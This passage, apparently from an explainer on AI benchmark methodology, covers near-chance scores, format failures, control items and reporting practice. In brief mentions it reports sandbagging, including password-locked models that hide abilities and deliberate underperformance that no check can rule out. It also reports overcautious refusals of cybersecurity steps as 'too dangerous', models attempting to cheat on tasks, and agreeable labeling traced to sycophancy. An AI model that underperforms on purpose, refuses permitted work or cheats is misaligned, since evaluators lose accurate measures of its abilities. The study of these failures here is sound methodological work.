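| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 47% | 22% | 56% |

Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs with different questions. Random guessing would score that high only about once in a thousand tries, so Fable 5 probably has some ability to judge those pairs, even allowing for the number of models tested. But the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because a few proposals appear in many of the pairs.

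When both proposals answered the same question, 16 of the 19 models scored below 50%. Although instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, the models often did so in their written justifications. Hiding the question raised the scores of 16 models and the average over all 19 by about 14 points, so the original prompt explains much of the poor performance on these pairs. But the new average was still only about 47%, whereas the held-out researchers agreed with the labels on 82% of the same pairs. Because these are only 18 of the 92 pairs, a 14-point gain on them would raise the overall score by only about three points.

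Other changes to the setup did not close the gap either. Swapping the order of the proposals moved Fable 5's stated probabilities by four points on average, no more than repeating the question in the same order did, so a position preference cannot explain its score. Baig and colleagues also tried leaving out the experts' scoring guide and adding examples of their judgments. The best result among these combinations was 66%, for Kimi K3 with both the guide and the examples. Opus 5 fell to 35% with examples but no guide. The models often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, rather than to judge the proposals better.

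The human figure is also uncertain. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which a researcher was strongly confident after a discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They then estimated how often other researchers' scores agreed. Before the discussion and filtering, agreement was 53%, barely better than chance. They report a higher figure, 83%, for the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. On the 52 pairs that remain after removing the four most frequent proposals, human agreement was about 70% and Fable 5 scored 62%, a small difference for so few pairs.

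Some readers of the study object that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources to judge the proposals carefully. The researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals, about ten minutes per proposal. These readers argue that the models wrote little, could not search the web and, unlike the researchers, could not discuss their judgments with anyone. The study tested part of this objection by varying how long the models reasoned. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and also rose when the model scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both tests, so a lack of reasoning time does not seem to explain most of the low scores. Web searches and discussion might still help. If the researchers judged too hastily, some labels may also be wrong, and a model could lose marks for better judgment.

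In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the benchmark on newer models. Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reports that two of them scored near chance and one below it. The whole 95% interval lies under 50% only if a model gets at most 36 of the 92 pairs (39%) right. A model that scores this low without giving invalid answers probably prefers some feature that the experts dislike, as the earlier models seem to have done when both proposals answered the same question. The rerun provides no evidence that general progress in AI has solved the problem.

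### Research judgment in other formats

The low scores on TASTE do not mean that models are bad at every part of research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on designing experiments and interpreting the results. A separate coding agent ran the experiments so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Unlike a model judging a proposal on TASTE, it could learn from each result before choosing the next experiment.

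Models again did worse than people when they had to write proposals. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature available in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. TASTE's format of choosing between two proposals cannot explain this gap, since the models wrote their own. But the comparison favors proposals that predict what a community will do, so a good idea that nobody pursued would count against the model.

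*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) tested ten models on 300 published articles from six disciplines. It reports that structured tools raised the scores of Fable 5 and three Qwen models from about 20–33 to 47–52, while Gemini 3.5 Flash gained very little. The tools may have provided useful information as well as a better format, so the increase does not show how much the models could already do without them.

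### Research pitches and what fine-tuning can show

*Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether models could predict the quality of a journal from a short description of a paper. The researchers turned 120 management articles into research pitches that gave the question and the theory but not the methods or results. The models had to sort the pitches into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited", that reflected where the articles had been published. Each tier contained 30 pitches, so chance accuracy was 25%.

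Eleven leading models averaged 31.1%, which would be near chance for a single model tested on 120 pitches. The researchers tried several prompts and kept the one that worked best for these models, so a carelessly chosen prompt probably doesn't explain the low scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 38.8%, but it sometimes reproduced material from the benchmark instead of naming a tier, so it may have been trained on the benchmark. Individual editors and editorial board members averaged 36.2%, and their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the 89 pitches where there was a clear winner.

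Part of the problem was how the models used the four labels. Six of the eleven never chose the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 called 87% of the pitches "strong". At most 30 of those roughly 104 answers could be right, so the model could not have scored above 38% even if it had labeled the other 16 pitches correctly, however well it could tell better pitches from worse ones. Gong and colleagues attribute this pattern to training that rewards agreeable answers.

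They then fine-tuned four models by training them further on 4,479 other pitches, each labelled with its journal's tier. The fine-tuned models scored between 55.0% and 59.2%, well above both the leading models and the experts.

The original low scores can't be explained by a scrambled answer key or by pitches that contained no clues to the tier, because either problem would have kept the fine-tuned models near 25% too. Ferrara's specially trained model served as the same kind of check in the introspection test.

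A higher score after fine-tuning does not by itself show that the models already had the ability. The models may have learned from the 4,479 examples to use all four labels, in which case the original format hid judgment they already had. They may also have learned which topics and theories good management journals publish, which is the knowledge the test was supposed to measure. Either would raise the score. The fine-tuned models could also compare two pitches directly and judge one-sentence summaries, although they had not trained on either task. They had therefore learned more than how to distribute labels, but they could have learned it before or during fine-tuning.

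The amount of training needed to raise a low score is some evidence of whether the model already had the ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide abilities unless a prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore them. If a few examples greatly improve the score on a broad task, the model probably had most of the ability already. An improvement after thousands of examples is ambiguous unless the researchers also report how much of it came from the first few.

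An evaluator could also correct the original model's use of labels without training it. The model would rank all 120 pitches, and the evaluator would label the top 30 exceptional, the next 30 strong, and so on. If this raised the score to nearly 60%, the labels were the main problem. If the score stayed near 31%, most of the fine-tuned models' advantage probably came from what they learned from the examples.

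### Whether failure in one format should count

Bowman (2023) argues in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that failure in one setting is not reliable evidence that a model lacks a skill, because it may succeed on a slightly reworded request. Firestone (2020) makes a related argument in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, using the distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is what it does under particular conditions. People who make grammatical errors when tired still know their language. Firestone therefore asks researchers to test people and machines under comparable constraints before drawing conclusions about differences in competence. Lampinen compares testing a language model without context to shouting a question at a stranger on the street, who may well avoid answering.

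The opposing view is that models are meant to follow ordinary instructions. Most users do not know that a different separator or two extra sentences would help, and they cannot compare sentence probabilities. For them, a model that fails when asked normally lacks the ability in any useful sense. Bowman's argument partly supports this view, because he treats such failures as evidence that developers cannot yet make models follow instructions reliably.

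A methodological objection is that if researchers can blame every failure on the prompt, no result could ever count against the claim that a model has an ability. Lampinen acknowledges that critics have raised this problem in linguistics, where they consider claims about competence essentially unfalsifiable. One success is enough to refute the claim that a model cannot do a task, but however many failures researchers observe, an untried prompt might still work.

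The best way to defend the claim that format caused a low score is to specify what help should raise it. Lampinen used three different prompts to test a prediction that could have failed: that two short example sentences would bring the error rate below the human one. Similar predictions did fail on TASTE, where the scoring guide, examples, longer reasoning and hidden questions brought no model to the estimated human level. Each reasonable attempt that fails makes it less likely that the format is to blame, though it cannot rule that out. The claim becomes untestable only if its defenders refuse to say what help they would allow.

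Those who emphasize ordinary use can reply that the kind of help matters too. A model given two example sentences still does nearly all the work itself, but a voting system that removes errors, or thousands of labelled examples, may supply much of the ability. This is a good reason to describe the help precisely, but not to ignore every result that needed some. Such results matter especially in safety assessments, because someone who wants to misuse a model can try many prompts and share one that works. A failure under the standard prompt therefore offers little reassurance.

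One way to handle the disagreement is to report both the score with an ordinary prompt and the score with specified help, as ARC Prize does for GPT-6 Astra. For the grammar dispute, these would correspond to the accuracy of the models' yes-or-no verdicts and the accuracy of their sentence probabilities. The gap between the two scores would show how much of the measured ability a user loses by asking in the ordinary way.

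Reporting two scores still requires someone to judge which prompt is ordinary. The score with help also depends on how hard the evaluators searched for a good setup, so they have to state the number of prompts, examples and runs. If both scores remain near chance after a serious search, as they have for most models on TASTE, the two sides have much less to disagree about. Anyone who argues that a better setup exists would have to find it and show that it works on new questions.

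## How evaluators check a near-chance result

### Guidance on unexpectedly low scores

Papers that introduce benchmarks rarely give readers enough information to tell a format failure from missing ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences held between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. 81.3% scored answers at least partly by exact matching, and 21.1% required structured output such as JSON. These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

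Bean and colleagues advise benchmark designers to measure only the intended phenomenon. If a test has a strict answer format, they recommend separately testing whether models can follow it, allowing retries, and validating any automated parser. Retries are safe only after an invalid answer, when they can raise a guessing model's score to chance but no higher. Retries after wrong answers would raise it above chance.

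They also recommend analysing errors to see whether failures come from the phenomenon being tested or from something else. They did not record how many of the 445 papers they reviewed included such an analysis. They found no such analysis in their worked example, the paper that introduced GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced a draft of voluntary practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's warning that prompt format may cause variation that the statistical analysis does not account for. According to the comment, the draft also covers debugging, sensitivity analyses and the need to qualify claims.

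*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. The network, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, tells evaluators to read transcripts of failed or anomalous runs, check a few early results against published scores, and investigate large discrepancies. These discrepancies can come from a wrong chat template, compression of the model or a provider's settings. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so it has no rule for deciding what a near-chance score means.

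Published scores are also an imperfect reference. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reports that three government institutes ran GSM8K on the same model, each with eight worked examples, but got different results and had to debug the discrepancy together.

METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives the most detailed advice on low scores. It divides failures into three groups. "Spurious" failures are easy to fix and unrelated to ability, "real" ones have no obvious fix, and "tradeoffs" have a fix that could cause problems on other tasks. METR classes scoring bugs and failures to follow simple formatting as spurious. It advises evaluators to fix these and rerun the task, patch them by hand, or count the run as a success. It also treats low success on relatively easy tasks as a warning sign, and recommends testing the whole procedure on a reference model whose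 approximate score is known.

METR calls these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It wrote them mainly for agents, which carry out long tasks and leave transcripts that show what went wrong. If a model ignores a multiple-choice question and prints "A", no single transcript shows the problem.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarizes the practice of the UK's AI Security Institute, whose researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures, try a range of prompting techniques and report both positive and negative results. The summary does not specify how many failed attempts would justify concluding that an ability is missing. The institute also increasingly analyses transcripts alongside scores. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that a pass rate alone does not show whether more engineering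 would help the model solve more tasks.

### Eight checks in order of cost

This guidance and the experiments described earlier suggest the following order:

| Check | Sign of a scoring failure | Sign of a format failure | Sign of missing ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the interval with the baseline | Score below chance with valid answers, which may mean a faulty key | Score below chance with many invalid answers | None, because a near-chance score fits all three explanations |
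| 2. Read raw outputs | Right answers marked wrong | Replies that ignore the question or instruction | Relevant attempts with mistaken reasoning |
| 3. Compute the valid-answer rate and count each answer | Low rate, although outputs contain clear answers | Low rate without clear answers, or one letter dominating | High rate and evenly spread letters (weak evidence) |
| 4. Re-score saved outputs | Clear rise in the score | Little change, with many outputs still lacking an answer | Little change, with nearly all outputs answered (weak evidence) |
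| 5. Run easy control items in the same format | Right answers marked wrong | Wrong or missing answers to trivial questions | Nearly all control items right |
| 6. Swap the option order | None | Same position chosen in both orders | Same wrong content chosen in both orders |
| 7. Change the layout of examples and history | None, if the scorer reads both layouts correctly | Clear rise on new questions | Near-chance scores in every reasonable layout |
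| 8. Use a second way of asking | None, if both scorers work | Clear success with the second method | Near-chance scores with both methods |

The first four checks need only the saved outputs. Control items take a few dozen new runs, while the last three checks can take hundreds.

Evaluators compare the score's uncertainty interval with a baseline, which is the chance level adjusted for an unbalanced answer key and raised if they picked the best of several formats. If the whole interval is above the baseline, the score is not near chance, and they can stop unless they want to know how much ability the format hides. If the interval includes both 25% and 45%, the test needs more questions. NIST has found that generalized linear mixed models, which can account for differences between questions, often quantify the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

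Thirty randomly chosen outputs are enough for a first reading, because a fault that affects 10% of outputs will appear in the sample about 96% of the time. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) also recommends reading successes, extreme scores and tasks on which repeated runs disagree. It describes an unexpectedly low result on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, where transcripts showed models declining key steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few cases but missed refusals that were worded differently, so a keyword search can't replace reading the transcripts.

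Control items should have the same layout, instruction and length limit as the test, and their correct answers should be spread evenly over the letters. If most of the answers were B, a model that always answers B would pass most of the items. Good control results do not completely rule out a format failure, since a model may follow the format on short questions but not on long ones. The strongest current models will probably pass most multiple-choice control items, so if one scores near chance on the test, cut-off answers, refusals and deleted history are more plausible causes than trouble with option letters.

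Repeating the same prompts cannot replace swapping the answer options. A model that always answers A and a model that can solve only the questions whose correct answer is A will get the same questions right every time, so repetition cannot distinguish them.

When testing prompt layouts, the evaluator should change one thing at a time, such as moving the examples into chat turns, removing them, or keeping more of the conversation history. The evaluator can also ask the questions a second way, by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. If the model's provider does not release probabilities, the evaluator can remove the options and ask an open question.

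The evaluator can stop as soon as one check explains the low score and a corrected run confirms the explanation. Concluding that the model lacks the ability takes more evidence: good results on the control items, near-chance scores in several layouts and with a second method, and an interval narrow enough to rule out any meaningful advantage over guessing. The evaluator should limit the search beforehand, such as to three layouts and one other method. If the model still fails the control items when the search ends, the ability remains unmeasured.

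None of these checks can rule out deliberate underperformance, because a model could underperform in every format. METR recommends actively trying to bring out a model's abilities, including by fine-tuning, partly because this makes it harder to rig a model to fail a test.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A benchmark has 600 four-option questions, and each letter is correct equally often. An evaluator runs a model on 400 of them, with two inline examples in each prompt, and holds back the other 200. The model gets 108 right, or 27.0%. The 95% interval is 22.9% to 31.6%, so the score is near chance.

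The evaluator reads 30 outputs. Most are a bare letter, usually A, but two give the text of an option instead. In the whole run, the harness found a letter in 376 of the 400 outputs, a valid-answer rate of 94%, and 301 of those letters were A. The evaluator re-scores the 24 unreadable outputs and finds a clear answer in 18, of which eight are right. This raises the score to 116 out of 400, or 29.0%. The scoring failure therefore lowered the score by only two points, and the new interval, 24.8% to 33.6%, still includes the chance level.

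Next, the evaluator gives the model 40 trivial questions in the same layout, such as which of four numbers is the largest. The model gets 14 right, or 35%. If it is right whenever it follows the instruction and 25% of the time otherwise, it followed the instruction on about 13% of these questions. Even the upper end of the confidence interval for its accuracy, about 50%, is far too low for questions this easy.

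The evaluator then reverses the order of the options in 100 test questions. The model answers A in both orders on 66 of them and chooses the same answer text on only 14. A model that picked letters uniformly at random would, on average, answer A twice on about six and choose the same text on 25. The model evidently cannot use this format properly, but the evaluator doesn't yet know whether it could answer the questions in another format.

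The evaluator tries three other layouts on 60 of the original questions: no examples, one inline example, and two chat-formatted examples. The chat-formatted examples work best. On the 200 held-back questions, the model scores 71.0% with them and 28.0% in the original layout. The evaluator diagnoses a format failure with a small scoring failure and doesn't need to try a second way of asking.

The same 27% score could have supported the opposite conclusion. If the model had answered 39 of the 40 control items correctly, spread its answers evenly over the letters, and scored near chance in every layout and under probability scoring, the evaluator could have reported no sign of the ability. An equivalence test on the original 400 answers would rule out an advantage over guessing of more than about six percentage points.

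### Reporting the result

The evaluator in the example could report the two layouts side by side:

| | Two inline examples | Two chat-formatted examples |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 400 | 200 new ones |
| Accuracy as first scored | 27.0% | 71.0% |
| 95% interval | 22.9% to 31.6% | 64.4% to 76.8% |
| Valid-answer rate | 94% | 99% |
| Most common answer | A, 80% of valid answers | B, 27% of valid answers |
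| Control items right | 14 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| How the evaluator chose the layout | Set in advance | Best of three on 60 other questions |
| Conclusion about knowledge | Not measured in this format | Well above chance |

Evaluators should be allowed to report a result as "not measured in this format." The 27.0% stays in the report because anyone planning to use that prompt needs to know how badly the model does with it, but nobody should cite it as a measure of what the model knows.

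Evaluators need evidence to label a result "not measured", such as failed control items, answers locked to one position, or a low valid-answer rate that re-scoring does not repair. Without that requirement, a developer could use the label to dismiss any disappointing score. In a safety assessment, the label must not count as reassurance, because it means evidence about the model's ability is missing.

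Some evaluators already limit what they report in similar ways. Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded a combination of model, dataset and prompt from their averages of stated confidence if fewer than 80% of its replies contained a readable number. METR (2026) estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The technology news site eWEEK (2026) notes that the higher figure is above the range that METR considers reliable for its test.

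Readers can check a verdict only if they can see the outputs. The International Network advises evaluators to keep full logs, along with the model version, provider, prompt templates and scoring settings. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that developers should also release logs by default, with restricted access where necessary.

### The bias from checking only low scores

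Evaluators who run these checks only after a low score will bias their results upwards, because they will mostly fix faults that lower scores. Faults can also raise scores. For instance, solved examples may reveal the answer's position, a model used to extract answers may supply its own, or the tested model may have seen the questions in training.

Luck adds to the bias. Suppose a model guesses on 100 two-option questions. If it scores below 50%, the evaluator reruns the test once and keeps the higher score. If the two sets of guesses are independent, the average reported score will be a little over 52%.

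Checking only near-chance scores can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a second model in the invented example can also answer 71% of the questions, but follows the inline format on 43% of them and guesses on the rest. It would score about 45%. Since that is well above chance, nobody would investigate, and the report would list the models at 71% and 45% even though both can answer the same share of questions.

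Under METR's guidelines, researchers who choose which runs to exclude or repeat should not use that discretion to lower the total score. METR accepts some upward bias as a result, and acknowledges that evaluators will overestimate a model if they wrongly treat real failures as spurious. This bias is reasonable when evaluators are estimating what a determined user could get out of a model, because an underestimate is then the more dangerous error. It is much harder to justify when they are ranking models or measuring progress.

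One remedy is to choose the checks in advance. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for preregistration, in which researchers commit to their methods before collecting data. For near-chance scores, the plan could state the valid-answer rate that triggers re-scoring, the pass mark for control items and the layouts to try. Planning takes time and can't cover every fault. For example, few evaluators would have anticipated the numerical overflow that affected Gemma 3 in the Ukrainian study.

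Evaluators can still investigate surprising results if they label the work as exploratory and confirm what they find separately. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, the author first noticed an effect of format in exploratory work, then preregistered a new experiment with 18 tests that could have refuted it, and none did.

Another remedy is to apply the same checks to every model, whatever its score. In the invented example, the control items in both layouts, the reversed questions, the trial layouts and the two runs on the held-back questions add up to 760 extra answers per model, compared with 400 in the original test. Ten models would need 7,600 extra answers. The evaluator could instead apply just the first four checks and the control items to every model, which adds 40 answers per model. If any model fails, the evaluator runs all the models in the new layout too.

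The International Network advises evaluators to score every model by the same criteria, but allows prompts to differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. The comparison is then fair only if the evaluator searches equally hard for a good prompt for each model.

Evaluators can choose a prompt format on one set of questions and score the model on another, so that a format that did well by luck doesn't inflate the final score. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Scoring on fewer questions makes the result less precise. If an evaluator keeps 100 of 400 four-option questions for the final score, the margin of error near chance doubles from about 4 to 8.5 points. A large benchmark can use a much smaller share for tuning.

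For a small benchmark, the split may be impractical. A quarter of TASTE's 92 pairs is 23, which would give a margin of error of about 20 points. The evaluator can instead average the scores from a few formats chosen in advance, as long as the separate scores are reported beside the average.
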